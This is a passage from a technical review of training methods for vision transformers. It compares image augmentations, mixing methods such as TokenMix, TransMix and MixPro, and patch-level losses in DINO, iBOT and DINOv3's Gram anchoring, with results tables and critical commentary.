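$$\tilde x = T_n(\dots T_1(x)), \qquad \tilde y = y$$

Each T is an operation picked at random from a fixed list, which includes rotation, shearing and changes of colour, contrast and sharpness. A strength setting controls how much each operation changes the image.

| Augmentation | What it disturbs | What a network can still use |
|---|---|---|
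| Mixup | Contrast: the edges of each object are fainter and overlap those of the other | Complete outlines and textures of both objects |
| CutMix | Completeness: the rectangle can hide a head or interrupt an outline | The remaining parts and their textures, at full contrast |
| RandAugment | Colour, brightness, orientation and sometimes sharpness | Usually one complete object, with its parts in their normal relation |

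### Tests on filtered images

Bai, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Vision Transformers by Revisiting High-frequency Components*, trained a vision transformer on ImageNet without these augmentations and then with each of them. They tested the networks on ordinary photographs and on photographs with either the fine or the coarse content removed.

To filter an image, the program computes its Fourier transform, in which each entry stands for a pattern with a horizontal frequency u and a vertical frequency v. It sets some entries to zero and converts the rest back into an image. With a filter size S and an image 224 pixels wide, the two filters keep these entries:

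$$\text{low-pass: } \min(|u|,|v|) \le \tfrac{S}{2} \qquad\qquad \text{high-pass: } \min(|u|,|v|) > \tfrac{224-S}{2}$$

As published, the low-pass formula keeps a pattern if either its horizontal or its vertical frequency is low, so it would keep fine vertical stripes. Using the larger of the two frequencies would remove them, and the published version may be a misprint.

| Training | Accuracy on ordinary images (%) | Rank of improvement, coarse content only | Rank of improvement, fine content only |
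|---|---|---|---|
| None of the three | 76.7 | – | – |
| CutMix | 80.8 | 1 | 3 |
| Mixup | 79.9 | 2 | 2 |
| RandAugment | 78.8 | 3 | 1 |

All three augmentations improved accuracy on ordinary images, but their ranking under one filter was the reverse of their ranking under the other. Bai and colleagues conclude that CutMix helps the network use global context and that RandAugment directs it to high-frequency detail. The conclusion about RandAugment is plausible, since changes of colour and brightness make coarse content less reliable while leaving many fine edges in place. The test does not establish the conclusion about CutMix, because a photograph without fine detail still contains colours and coarse textures, and a network can do well on it without using the arrangement of an object's parts.

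The same study also disturbed fine detail on purpose. It trained a ViT-B partly on adversarial examples, which are images with tiny changes computed to increase the loss. When the changes were limited to high frequencies, accuracy on ordinary images rose from 82.0% to 83.0%, and the network also became better at classifying images that contained only fine content. Low-frequency changes had no such benefit, with accuracy at 81.9%. Before this treatment, the ViT-B was worse than a ResNet-50 on fine content, although it was more accurate on ordinary photographs. (Training with a convolutional teacher also narrowed this gap.)

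An augmentation's benefit also depends on the rest of the training recipe. In *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers*, Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal (2022) trained a transformer to resist adversarial examples and tried all 16 combinations of Mixup, CutMix, RandAugment and random erasing, which blanks out part of the image. Using none of them gave 3.84 points more accuracy under attack than using all four, and did not reduce accuracy on clean images. They suggest that the attacks already make training hard enough. Bai and colleagues kept the strong augmentations and still gained from adversarial examples, but their adversarial examples changed the pixels half as much.

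### Is CutMix suited to transformers?

In *TokenMix* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2022), CutMix raised the accuracy of a DeiT-B by 2.9 points, from 75.8% without mixing to 78.7%. Adding CutMix to Mixup raised it by 1.8 points, from 80.0% to 81.8%. CutMix was designed to stop convolutional networks from relying too heavily on one local region. These substantial gains conflict with the paper's argument that this benefits transformers little because every layer already has access to the whole image. Mixup alone outperformed CutMix alone, the reverse of Bai and colleagues' result, so neither ranking holds for every training recipe.

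The argument is stronger if it claims that transformers can benefit more from a different kind of mixing. TokenMix mixes in several blocks of whole patches rather than a single rectangle. Each block is at least 14 patches in size, and together they cover half the image. Liu, Liu and colleagues expected that scattering the mixed regions would force the network to connect distant patches. To test the effect of the regions alone, they kept CutMix's labels and exchanged individual patches at random instead of one rectangle. This raised a DeiT-S's accuracy from 79.8% to 80.6% and lowered a ResNet-50's from 79.3% to 78.3%.

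This difference between architectures fits their explanation, but it could also come from how each architecture handles the artificial edges that scattered patches create all over the image. A convolutional filter that slides across these edges mixes pixels from both photographs, whereas a transformer whose patch grid matches the mask starts with patches that each come from one photograph. Accuracy alone cannot show whether the transformer benefits from better long-range processing or from these unmixed patches.

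CutMix's label can also be wrong. If the pasted rectangle shows only the wall behind the cat, the label is still 0.3 for "cat". TokenMix corrects this with a teacher network that marks the parts of each photograph that indicate its class. The label for each class is the fraction of its marked evidence that remains visible in the mixed image. If 90% of the dog evidence and 10% of the cat evidence remain, the label is 0.9 for "dog" and 0.1 for "cat".

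TransMix, which Chen, Sun and colleagues (2021) introduced in a paper of that name, keeps CutMix's rectangle and takes the label from the network's own attention:

$$\lambda_{\text{attn}} = \sum_i A_i M_i$$

A_i is the attention weight from the class token to patch i in the last layer, averaged over heads. If the dog photograph fills 70% of the image but receives half the attention, λ_attn is 0.5. The label used in the experiments is the average of λ_attn and the area fraction, which here is 0.6 for "dog".

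Attention is unreliable early in training. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *MixPro*, therefore change the balance gradually:

$$\lambda = \alpha\,\lambda_{\text{attn}} + (1-\alpha)\,\lambda_{\text{area}}$$

The factor α is the cosine similarity between the network's output and the area-based label, so it grows as the network fits the mixed images. In the example, the dog's label is 0.66 when α is 0.2 and 0.54 when α is 0.8. MixPro also changes the region, exchanging squares whose width is a multiple of the patch width. Squares four patches wide worked best.

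The three papers together show how much the region and the label each contribute for DeiT-S on ImageNet:

| Region | Label based on | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One rectangle (CutMix) | Area | 79.8 |
| Several blocks | Area | 80.6 |
| Squares four patches wide | Area | 80.8 |
| One rectangle | Teacher's evidence | 80.5 |
| One rectangle | Area and attention (TransMix) | 80.7 |
| One rectangle | Shift from area to attention | 81.1 |
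| Several blocks | Teacher's evidence (TokenMix) | 80.8 |
| Squares four patches wide | Shift from area to attention (MixPro) | 81.3 |

A better region and a better label each help, but their gains overlap. In TokenMix, the region adds 0.8 points and the label adds 0.7, but together they add 1.0. TokenMix's label also contains information from a much stronger network (86.1% accuracy), so part of the label's gain is distillation.

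When the TransMix team cut test images into squares and shuffled them, average accuracy was 62.8% with TransMix and 58.4% without it. The better classifier thus depended less on where the pieces were. So a model can use evidence from across an image more accurately without relying more on the image's layout.

### Mixing and dense tasks

All three teams also tested their networks on dense tasks. On Pascal Context, a segmentation dataset, a DeiT-S with a linear decoder scored 49.1 mIoU after ordinary pretraining, 49.7 after TransMix and 50.3 after MixPro. TokenMix raised the score of a DeiT-S on ADE20K from 42.3 to 44.5 mIoU, and the improvements were smaller for DeiT-T and DeiT-B.

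These scores show that a refined form of mixing is a better starting point for segmentation than CutMix. They do not show whether mixing itself makes frozen patch tokens more or less local, because the teams fine-tuned the whole network for each task, even with the linear decoder, and the baselines had already used CutMix. One could test this by training two supervised transformers, one with mixing and one without, then freezing both and comparing their patch tokens on segmentation and keypoint matching.

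### The role of augmentation in DINO and MAE

DINO's loss compares crops with different colour changes, so it pushes the network to ignore exact colour. Without these changes, two crops of a brown dog on a lawn would contain similar amounts of brown and green, and the network could match them from their colours alone. Removing every augmentation except cropping and resizing reduced ImageNet accuracy by 27.6 points for SimCLR and 13.1 points for BYOL, two earlier joint-embedding methods that used convolutional networks.

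Small crops instead train the student to infer the whole from a part. In Caron and colleagues' tests, adding small crops raised DINO's linear probing accuracy by 3.6 points.

MAE, by contrast, alters each image once and then hides patches of the altered image, so the input and the target have the same colours. If the alteration turns a dog blue, the network should predict blue fur. Augmentation adds variety, which the random masks already supply, but does not train the network to ignore colour. This explains why MAE needs little augmentation beyond cropping, but not why colour changes slightly reduced its accuracy.

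These differences complicate the comparison of contrastive and masked models on noisy images. Vanyan and colleagues added noise to street scenes and used frozen features to classify the patches. MAE did worse than the other models at every noise frequency, including low frequencies, which it should have handled relatively well if masked models depended mainly on high frequencies. The researchers suggest that colour augmentation may have made the other models more robust, but they did not retrain any models to test this.

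### Mixing as a pretraining task

Image mixing can also replace MAE's empty positions. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *MixMAE*, wanted to pretrain Swin and other hierarchical transformers, which shrink the token grid in stages and need a complete grid as input. Their program fills the gaps in one photograph with patches from others. By default it combines four photographs, each of which supplies a quarter of the patches. After encoding, it separates the tokens by photograph, adds mask tokens for the missing positions, and has a decoder reconstruct each original. For two photographs, the loss is

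$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert (\hat x_1 - x_1)\odot(1-M)\rVert_2^2 + \lVert (\hat x_2 - x_2)\odot M\rVert_2^2$$

In MixMAE, each token can attend only to tokens from its own image, so the method is close to running MAE on several images that share one grid. In tests with two images and a Swin-B, fine-tuned accuracy was 84.6% when patches from the other image filled the masked positions and 84.1% when a learned mask token did. Filling them with the image's own missing patches in shuffled order made the task easier and reduced accuracy to 82.6%.

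*Mixed Autoencoder for Self-supervised Visual Representation Learning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tests mixing photographs with a plain ViT-B. When tokens could attend across photographs, accuracy after fine-tuning was 82.4%, compared with 82.7% for MAE, and ADE20K segmentation was 45.0 mIoU, compared with 46.1. Restricting attention to tokens from the same photograph raised the scores to 82.6% and 45.9 mIoU.

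Liu, Huang and colleagues attribute the problem to mixing making reconstruction harder. Chen, Liu and colleagues argue instead that mixing makes the task too easy, because a green cucumber in one photograph can help to predict a green forest in another. They prove that a mixed input has at least as much information about the target as a masked one. But if the program picks the photographs independently, the cucumber provides no information about the forest, and the two inputs are equally informative. The experiment shows that attention between photographs causes the problem, but an irrelevant photograph could cause it simply by interfering with reconstruction.

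The final method, MixedAE, makes use of the distraction by adding a loss that trains each token to resemble tokens from its own photograph and differ from the others. After 1,600 epochs of pretraining, followed by fine-tuning, MixedAE scored 0.3 points higher than MAE on ImageNet and 1.7 points higher on ADE20K. Adding the same loss without mixing images made the network much worse, so the benefit came from combining the two.

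### Training DINOv2 with cropping alone

Moutakanni, Oquab and colleagues (2024), in *You Don't Need Domain-Specific Data Augmentations When Scaling Self-Supervised Learning*, tested whether joint-embedding methods need colour changes. They trained DINOv2 with four sets of augmentations. The original set changes the colours of each crop separately. The "shared" set applies the same changes to all crops of an image, so it still produces new training images but no longer trains the network to match crops with different colour changes. The third set only crops and resizes. The last set cuts out squares 224 or 98 pixels wide at a fixed zoom.

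With a ViT-L, sharing the colour changes lowered linear probing accuracy by 1.3 points after training on ImageNet, but by only 0.4 points after training on LVD-142M, a collection of 142 million images. Removing the colour changes did much more harm on ImageNet than sharing them, but the difference nearly disappeared with enough data. The team concludes that augmentation helps mainly by enlarging the training set, and that learning to ignore the changes matters less.

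The shared set does not completely separate these two effects. The team measured how similar a network's outputs were for 16 altered versions of one image. The average cosine similarity was 0.69 with the original set, 0.64 with the shared set and 0.58 with cropping and resizing alone, so networks trained on the shared set had still learned some of the invariance.

The choice of training settings can also make augmentation seem more necessary than it is. On ImageNet with only cropping and resizing, settings chosen for long training on large datasets gave 49.6% accuracy, while settings chosen for ImageNet gave 78.7%. Changing only the learning rate raised the first figure to 74.2%. Some of the large drops in accuracy in earlier studies may therefore have come from settings that suited only the full set of augmentations.

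To separate augmentation from loss, the team also trained on LVD-142M with and without the patch loss that DINOv2 shares with iBOT. All scores are from linear readouts:

| Augmentation | ImageNet, no patch loss (%) | ImageNet, with patch loss (%) | ADE20K, no patch loss (mIoU) | ADE20K, with patch loss (mIoU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.0 | 84.4 | 41.4 | 45.6 |
| Shared | 82.6 | 84.0 | 40.7 | 44.8 |
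| Crop and resize | 82.6 | 83.5 | 40.3 | 44.4 |
| Crop only | 82.1 | 83.4 | 40.6 | 43.5 |

For classification, the augmentations made slightly more difference than the patch loss. Going from cropping alone to the original augmentations added 1.0 to 1.9 points, and the patch loss added 0.4 to 1.4. For segmentation, the patch loss mattered more, adding 2.9 to 4.2 points, while the original augmentations added 0.8 to 2.1. The version without the patch loss also had no masked patches in its input, so some of the gain from the patch loss could come from masking.

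Colour changes are evidently not the main reason that DINOv2's frozen features outperform MAE's. A DINOv2 ViT-L trained on ImageNet-22K with cropping as the only augmentation reached 84.0% on ImageNet and 43.5 mIoU on ADE20K, while a larger MAE model reached 78.0% and 33.3. MAE was trained on less data, but that alone probably doesn't explain the gap, because an even larger I-JEPA model trained on ImageNet-22K scored only 71.3% and 32.0.

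## Training experiments that combine image-level and patch-level losses

A network can train on an image-level loss and a patch-level loss at the same time. In Moutakanni and colleagues' experiments, DINOv2's patch loss improved segmentation, but a network can segment a dog without telling its ear from its flank. Other experiments examined the effect on patch tokens more closely by adding or removing a loss, or by changing the prediction target or the mask.

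### A weighted sum of two losses

Park and colleagues tried the simplest combination, a weighted sum of SimMIM's pixel loss and MoCo v3's contrastive loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimMIM}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{MoCo}}$$

The training loss combines SimMIM's patch-level loss with MoCo v3's image-level loss, using a weight λ that gives SimMIM alone at 0 and MoCo v3 alone at 1. Models trained on a mixture of the two losses had higher ImageNet accuracy than models trained on either alone, both under linear probing and after fine-tuning.

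A small weight λ can still give the contrastive loss a large effect, because the two losses have different scales. With about 1,000 images per batch, the InfoNCE loss is about ln 1,000, or 6.9, when the model cannot tell the images apart, while the average error of a predicted pixel is usually below 1.

The hybrid model with λ = 0.2 behaved like SimMIM in its early layers, where attention depended on which token was attending and the features gained high-frequency content. It behaved like MoCo v3 in its last layers, where attention became nearly the same for all tokens and the high frequencies declined.

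The hybrid has a patch-level loss, yet its final attention resembles that of a purely contrastive model, so its final patch tokens may not describe their own patches well. This matters because many applications use the last layer's output. Park and colleagues tested the hybrids only on ImageNet classification, which does not measure how well each token describes its patch. Some of the gain could also come from more varied input, since MoCo v3 uses two augmented crops and SimMIM uses images with hidden patches.

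### DINO with and without a patch loss

Weng and colleagues made the most direct test of what a patch loss does to patch tokens. For each of four sizes of vision transformer, all with 16-pixel patches, they trained DINO on ImageNet for 300 epochs, then trained it again with iBOT's patch loss added at equal weight. The two runs at each size had the same architecture, augmentations and optimiser settings.

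In the table, the first number in each cell is for DINO alone and the second is for DINO with iBOT. All scores come from frozen backbones, and higher is better.

| Test | ViT-S | ViT-B | ViT-L | ViT-H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet k-NN (%) | 70.9 → 71.3 | 76.4 → 77.0 | 79.4 → 80.4 | 74.5 → 78.1 |
| VOC segmentation (mIoU) | 53.1 → 56.0 | 65.6 → 67.9 | 71.9 → 79.6 | 72.9 → 82.0 |
| VOC detection (average precision) | 42.9 → 44.0 | 52.6 → 54.3 | 59.7 → 69.1 | 58.9 → 68.9 |
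| DAVIS tracking | 60.1 → 59.3 | 61.8 → 55.5 | 62.9 → 63.1 | 62.2 → 62.6 |
| Finding the same Oxford landmark | 13.3 → 12.0 | 14.6 → 13.7 | 12.9 → 12.0 | 9.1 → 9.1 |
| Finding the source of an altered copy | 84.1 → 83.7 | 87.6 → 87.1 | 89.7 → 90.6 | 88.7 → 88.3 |

The patch loss improved classification, segmentation and detection at every model size. It usually lowered scores slightly on the two retrieval tasks, which require telling similar buildings or photographs apart, though on a similar test with Paris landmarks it helped three of the four sizes. For ViT-B, segmentation rose by 2.3 points while tracking fell by 6.3. In the tracking videos, the ViT-B with iBOT was more likely to swap the outlines of two similar dogs when they overlapped, and it often failed to recover an animal that had passed behind something.

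Segmentation and tracking both use patch tokens, so "better local features" cannot describe this result. Weng and colleagues therefore measured appearance and correspondence separately, without human labels.

**Appearance.** The first test asks how well a linear model can predict what a patch looks like from its frozen token. The description of each patch consists of 122 numbers in six groups: average colour, colour histograms, edge directions, energy at different spatial frequencies, a histogram of local texture patterns, and the main components of the raw pixels. The team fitted the linear model on 10,000 images and tested it on 10,000 others. For each of the 122 numbers, the score is

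$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_j (\hat y_j - y_j)^2}{\sum_j (y_j - \bar y)^2}$$

where y_j is the true value for patch j, ŷ_j the prediction and ȳ the average over all test patches. A perfect prediction scores 1, and a model that predicts the average every time scores 0.

The second test, correspondence, cuts a small crop out of a photograph, usually a tenth of its area, and enlarges it to the network's full input size. It then matches each patch token of the crop to the most similar patch token of the complete photograph. Patch matching accuracy is the share of matches that land inside the region the crop came from. Random matches would be right about 10% of the time. The test does not require the exact position, so matching a dog's ear to its cheek counts as correct if the crop included the cheek. Other scores measure whether the matches agree on where the crop was.

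The two tests gave opposite results in small and large models:

| Model | Effect of iBOT on matching accuracy, last layer (points) | Effect of iBOT on appearance, last layer |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | −11.8 | Little overall change; colour and edge directions slightly better |
| ViT-B | −16.9 | Little overall change; colour and edge directions slightly better |
| ViT-L | +3.3 | All six groups worse |
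| ViT-H | +4.0 | All six groups worse, especially edge directions and texture |

In the ViT-B, the token for the dog's ear still recorded its colour and edges about as well as before, but it no longer stood out from the tokens around it. In the ViT-L and ViT-H, patches were easier to match, but a linear model could recover less of their colour and texture from the last layer. This loss occurred mainly in the deep layers, and some earlier layers improved slightly. A nonlinear decoder might still recover the colour and texture that the linear model missed.

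The harm to small models developed during training. With iBOT, the matching accuracy of the ViT-S and ViT-B peaked early and then declined, while with DINO alone it generally improved or held steady. The ViT-S with iBOT was ahead on DAVIS at some earlier checkpoints, so a short training run could have led to the opposite conclusion about the patch loss.

This experiment does not cleanly isolate the effect of the patch loss. Turning on iBOT also hides patches from the student, so the class-token loss is computed on partly hidden crops. A run with hidden patches but no patch loss would separate the two effects, but Weng and colleagues did not train one. They also trained each model only once, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little, though the 16.9-point drop is much harder to dismiss.

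Comparisons between model sizes are weaker than comparisons within each size, because training settings also differed between sizes. The two larger models randomly skipped layers at a higher rate during training, and the ViT-H used half the batch size and a lower learning rate. With DINO alone, the ViT-H had a lower k-NN accuracy than the much smaller ViT-B, which suggests that these settings suited the ViT-H poorly. Some of iBOT's large benefit for the ViT-H may therefore reflect a weak baseline. The contrast between ViT-B and ViT-L is more convincing because their settings differ less.

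### Patch features that decay in long training

*DINOv3* reports a related problem in a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained with both DINO's image-level loss and iBOT's patch-level loss. Linear-classifier accuracy on ImageNet rose throughout training, but segmentation performance on VOC, which uses the patch tokens, peaked after about 200,000 steps and then fell below its early level. A 1.1-billion-parameter model showed a milder decline. The problem appears in long training runs with models larger than ViT-L.

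At 200,000 steps, the patches that the network treated as most similar to a chosen patch formed a smooth, compact region. By 600,000 steps, they increasingly included unrelated patches. Over the same period, patch tokens became more similar to the class token. This fits the idea that image-level information was displacing local information, although the two trends could also have a common cause. The decay is a different problem from high-norm patch tokens, since the norms of the patch vectors stayed stable.

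Differences in what was measured and how long the models trained may explain why these results seem to conflict with those of Weng and colleagues, who saw a decline during training in small models and none in large ones. At 4,096 images per step, DINOv3's decline began after about 820 million images. A complete run by Weng and colleagues covered about 384 million, so their ViT-L and ViT-H may have stopped training long before a similar decline could begin.

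### Anchoring the similarities between patches

The remedy in DINOv3, Gram anchoring, preserves the pattern of similarities between patches from an earlier stage of training. Let X be a matrix with one row per patch token, each scaled to length one. The product XXᵀ, called the Gram matrix, then holds the cosine similarity of every pair of patches in the image. The loss compares the student's Gram matrix with that of a "Gram teacher", an earlier checkpoint whose patch features were still good:

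$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Gram}} = \lVert X_S X_S^{\top} - X_G X_G^{\top} \rVert_F^2$$

This is the sum of squared differences between the two tables of similarities. The loss does not compare the features themselves, so training can go on changing them as long as the similarities stay the same. Three patches with two features each show what this allows:

| Change | Ear | Flank | Grass | Ear–flank similarity | Ear–grass similarity | Flank–grass similarity |
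|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gram teacher | (1, 0) | (0.8, 0.6) | (0, 1) | 0.8 | 0 | 0.6 |
| All features rotated by 90° | (0, 1) | (−0.6, 0.8) | (−1, 0) | 0.8 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Grass drifts to the flank's position | (1, 0) | (0.8, 0.6) | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 |

In the second row every vector has moved, but the similarities are the same, so the loss is zero. This holds for any rotation matrix R, because (XR)(XR)ᵀ = XRRᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ. In the third row only one patch has moved, and the loss is 2 × (0.8² + 0.4²) = 1.6, because it counts each pair of patches twice. Gram anchoring thus penalises the kind of drift that spoiled DINOv3's patch features, but allows the features to change together as long as their similarities stay the same.

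The developers added this loss only after a million steps, when the patch features had already decayed. Dense tasks improved within the next 10,000 steps. The iBOT loss also began to fall faster, while the DINO loss hardly changed. The developers refreshed the Gram teacher every 10,000 steps by copying the current averaged teacher into it.

In a second version, the Gram teacher receives the image at twice the normal width and height. Its finer grid of features then shrinks to the size of the student's grid, which averages out some of the noise. These are the results for the different teachers, all with linear readouts:

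| Gram teacher | ImageNet (%) | ADE20K (mIoU) | Depth error on NYUv2 (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2 | 50.3 | 0.307 |
| Step 200,000, normal resolution | 88.0 | 53.6 | 0.285 |
| Step 200,000, doubled resolution | 88.0 | 55.7 | 0.281 |
| Step 100,000, doubled resolution | 87.9 | 55.7 | 0.284 |

Segmentation improved by more than five points, while classification fell by 0.2 points. A Gram teacher from step 1,000,000 gave worse results. That comparison changes only the source of the target similarities, so it is good evidence that the benefit comes partly from the quality of the early similarities, not merely from adding another loss.

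The finished DINOv3 model also outperformed DINOv2 on dense tasks, scoring 55.9 against 49.5 mIoU on ADE20K and 64.4% against 60.1% when matching points on an object across different views. These gains cannot be attributed to Gram anchoring alone, because DINOv3 is also six times larger than DINOv2, was trained on more data and encodes position differently. But size alone is not enough to produce these gains, since Web-DINO, another team's model with 7 billion parameters, scored only 42.7 mIoU on ADE20K.

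The developers used Gram anchoring again when they adapted the model to larger images, and dense performance dropped considerably without it. They did not need it when they trained smaller transformers with the finished model as a fixed teacher. The decay may therefore depend on feedback between a student and a teacher averaged from the student's own weights, though the smaller models may also have avoided it because of their size.

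In *HERO*, Li, Amidi and colleagues (2026) applied the method to microscope images of tissue. They trained with the DINO and iBOT losses for 450,000 steps, then added Gram anchoring for 20,000 more, using the checkpoint from step 200,000 as the anchor. The anchor received larger crops without colour changes. HERO was more robust to differences between hospitals and scanners than the other pathology models they compared, but those models also differed in data and training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of Gram anchoring.

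### Two anchors for one network

A network that copies the similarities of an earlier checkpoint will also copy that checkpoint's weaknesses. Weng and colleagues tested this in two runs that trained a network with DINO and iBOT and switched on Gram anchoring at epoch 260. One run used the network's own epoch-250 checkpoint as the anchor, and the other used the epoch-250 checkpoint of the matching network trained with DINO alone. From epoch 270, both runs refreshed the anchor from their own averaged teacher, so the initial choice of anchor acted directly for only ten epochs.

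The second anchor comes from a separately trained network whose features point in unrelated directions, so a loss that compared features one by one would make little sense. Gram anchoring can still pass on that network's similarities between features, because rotating the features does not change them.

For ViT-B, the effect was large:

| ViT-B trained with DINO and iBOT | Patch matching accuracy (%) | DAVIS tracking |
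|---|---|---|
| No Gram anchoring | 24.8 | 55.5 |
| Anchor from the same network | 30.1 | 57.6 |
| Anchor from DINO alone | 40.8 | 61.4 |

DINO alone had reached about 41.7% in matching and 61.8 in tracking, so the DINO anchor reversed nearly all of the drop iBOT had caused. Segmentation and detection changed little. Some appearance scores rose slightly and others fell slightly, as expected if appearance was not where the small model was weak.

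The same method did not improve matching in ViT-L. The DINO anchor lowered both patch matching accuracy and the overlap between the matched region and the true one. It improved all six groups of appearance scores in the last layer, though they stayed below those of DINO alone. It also improved tracking but somewhat worsened segmentation and detection, while the network's own anchor improved segmentation and detection but somewhat worsened tracking.

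In both model sizes, the DINO anchor mainly restored what DINO had preserved better than iBOT, which was correspondence in ViT-B and appearance in ViT-L. Weng and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis. The effect of the anchor is fairly well supported because the two runs differ only in the first anchor, but there is only one run of each kind.

Anchoring may fail to improve matching because the Gram loss only constrains similarities between patches of the same crop, while matching compares patches from two crops. In the three-patch example, suppose one crop has the features in the first row and another has those in the second. The Gram loss is zero for both crops, but the ear in the second crop, at (0, 1), has a similarity of 0 to the ear in the first crop and 1 to the grass there. A trained network is unlikely to rotate its features this drastically between crops, but the Gram loss does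 not prevent a milder mismatch.

### Very different teachers, similar students

A patch-level loss also needs a target, which can range from raw pixels to another network's features. *Exploring Target Representations for Masked Autoencoders* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) tested how much this choice matters. Its method, dBOT, uses MAE's layout with 75% of the patches hidden, but the student predicts a fixed teacher's features for the hidden patches instead of their pixels. After 800 epochs, the student becomes the teacher of a new student that starts from random weights.

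The first teachers were a supervised DeiT, DINO, MAE, a DALL-E tokenizer like the one that supplies BEiT's codes, and a network with random weights. Each row gives the scores of the first teacher and then of the students after one and two stages, all ViT-B and all fine-tuned:

| First teacher | ImageNet (%): teacher, stage 1, stage 2 | ADE20K (mIoU): teacher, stage 1, stage 2 |
|---|---|---|
| DeiT | 81.8, 83.6, 84.3 | 46.4, 49.2, 50.4 |
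| DINO | 83.2, 84.2, 84.5 | 46.8, 49.7, 50.4 |
| MAE | 83.6, 84.3, 84.4 | 48.1, 49.6, 50.4 |
| DALL-E tokenizer | 81.1, 83.5, 84.4 | 31.9, 47.4, 49.6 |
| Random weights | 77.3, 83.4, 84.5 | 25.7, 47.0, 49.1 |

On ImageNet, the gap between the best and worst starting teachers shrank from 6.3 points to 0.9 after one stage and 0.2 after two. The random teacher's features are a scrambled version of the pixels, and Liu and colleagues found that they work much like MAE's pixel targets.

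Attention distances also converged. They differed greatly among the teachers, but after two stages the students' distances were similar to one another and shorter than the teachers'. A student that learned from DINO, whose late heads all attend across the image, did not attend as far as DINO does. In this setting, how far tokens attend evidently depends more on predicting hidden patches than on the content of the predicted features.

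The first stage isolates the effect of the target, because the student's architecture, the masks and the loss are the same for every teacher. By the second stage the students are much more alike, because each one learns from a network that already went through the same training, and the original teacher can influence it only indirectly. Fine-tuning then narrows the differences further. Liu and colleagues conclude that the target needs no careful design if training has several stages. Their evidence supports this for fine-tuned networks but is weaker for frozen features.

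The timing of teacher updates affected accuracy more than the choice of initial teacher. With a random initial teacher, two stages of 800 epochs gave 84.5% on ImageNet, compared with 83.6% for one stage of 1,600. Teachers updated continuously as a running average of the student, as in iBOT, gave 82.1% to 83.9%.

### Predicting several layers at once

The choice of target makes a large difference when features are frozen and training has a single stage. Lowe and colleagues followed their tests of single target layers with a method called Bootleg, which keeps I-JEPA's general layout but changes the target for each hidden patch. Bootleg takes the averaged teacher's outputs after blocks 1, 4, 8 and 12, normalises each separately and joins them into one vector. For a patch on the dog's ear, the student therefore has to predict both early features, which stay close to colours and edges, and more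 abstract ones.

They trained a series of ViT-S models for 300 epochs, changing only the target:

| Target | ImageNet, attentive probe (%) | ADE20K, linear (mIoU) |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 66.7 | 17.7 |
| Block 12 | 68.6 | 18.8 |
| Pixels and block 12 | 70.0 | 21.7 |
| Blocks 1 to 4 | 69.5 | 21.0 |
| Blocks 5 to 8 | 72.2 | 23.0 |
| Blocks 9 to 12 | 69.7 | 19.7 |
| Blocks 1, 4, 8 and 12, joined | 74.4 | 26.6 |
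| Blocks 1, 4, 8 and 12, averaged | 69.8 | 19.8 |

Predicting four layers spread across the teacher's depth improved both classification and segmentation, so there was no trade-off between image-level and patch-level information at this size. Averaging those layers removed most of the benefit, probably because features at different depths do not share a format. The early layers may also keep training stable. In longer runs, a model that predicted only the last layer lost k-NN accuracy after about 200 epochs and its features occupied progressively fewer directions, while Bootleg kept improving.

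A separate series kept Bootleg's target and changed only the mask:

| Mask | ImageNet, attentive probe (%) | ADE20K, linear (mIoU) |
|---|---|---|
| Random patches, 75% hidden | 54.4 | 9.5 |
| Cyclic blocks, as in CAPI, about 70% hidden | 74.0 | 25.8 |
| Four blocks, original I-JEPA code | 72.6 | 24.5 |
| Four blocks, corrected code | 74.4 | 26.6 |

Masking blocks instead of scattered patches changed the ImageNet score by about 20 points, far more than any change of target did. The share of hidden patches cannot explain this, because the cyclic blocks hide almost as many as the random mask. Lowe and colleagues, much like Xie and Alanwar, argue that scattered masks let a student guess a hidden patch's features from a visible neighbour, particularly features from deep in the network.

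The effects of target and mask also depend on each other. In a small MAE with pixel targets, switching to block masking raised the attentive probe score by only 0.9 points, and then predicting several hidden layers instead of pixels added another 6.1. A test that varies only the target or the mask therefore measures its effect only for the chosen setting of the other.

The size of the target's effect is uncertain. When Lowe and colleagues started from I-JEPA and changed only the target, accuracy rose by 7.0 points. When they started from the complete Bootleg recipe and reverted only the target, accuracy fell by 0.4 points, to 73.9%. But in their comparison of targets, predicting the last block alone gave 68.6%, apparently under nearly the same recipe. Predicting several layers helped in every comparison, but its advantage over predicting only the last one could range from negligible to large,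 depending on details of the set-up.

Bootleg has no image-level loss, so comparing it with iBOT helps show what such a loss adds. With a ViT-B, both methods scored 79.2% under the attentive probe, but iBOT scored higher with a linear probe (78.8% against 76.7%) and in segmentation (32.6 against 30.9 mIoU). With a ViT-L, Bootleg scored higher under the attentive probe and in segmentation. A patch-level loss with suitable targets can therefore produce frozen features with nearly as much class information as a loss that compares whole images. The gap under linear probing suggests that an image-level loss still helps gather this information into one vector.

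### Masks that follow the edges of objects

All these methods choose which patches to hide without regard to their content, so in a photograph of a dog on a large lawn, most of the hidden patches will be plain grass. *Vision Pretraining for Dense Spatial Perception* instead hides the patches that contain object and surface boundaries, and also gives them a geometric target.

The method extends DINO and iBOT. At every step, the teacher predicts where straight boundary segments run through the image, representing curves as chains of short segments. The method masks every patch that a segment crosses, in addition to the randomly masked patches. At these boundary patches, the student predicts iBOT's usual target and, for each position, the distance to the nearby segment, the segment's direction, and two angles that locate its ends. The student must therefore use the surrounding patches to work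 out where an edge runs, such as the outline of a dog's ear.

The teacher starts from random weights, so it cannot detect boundaries at first. A small, fixed network supplies corner points, which the program combines with the teacher's rough predictions to propose segments. It then discards any segment whose support could easily have arisen by chance. The student predicts distances and angles as probabilities over a set of intervals. Training collapsed when it predicted them as continuous numbers, whereas probabilities can be centred and sharpened, as in DINO, to stabilise training.

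The method's parts were tested on a ViT-L trained on ImageNet. Depth accuracy, measured with a linear readout, is the share of pixels whose predicted depth is within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth.

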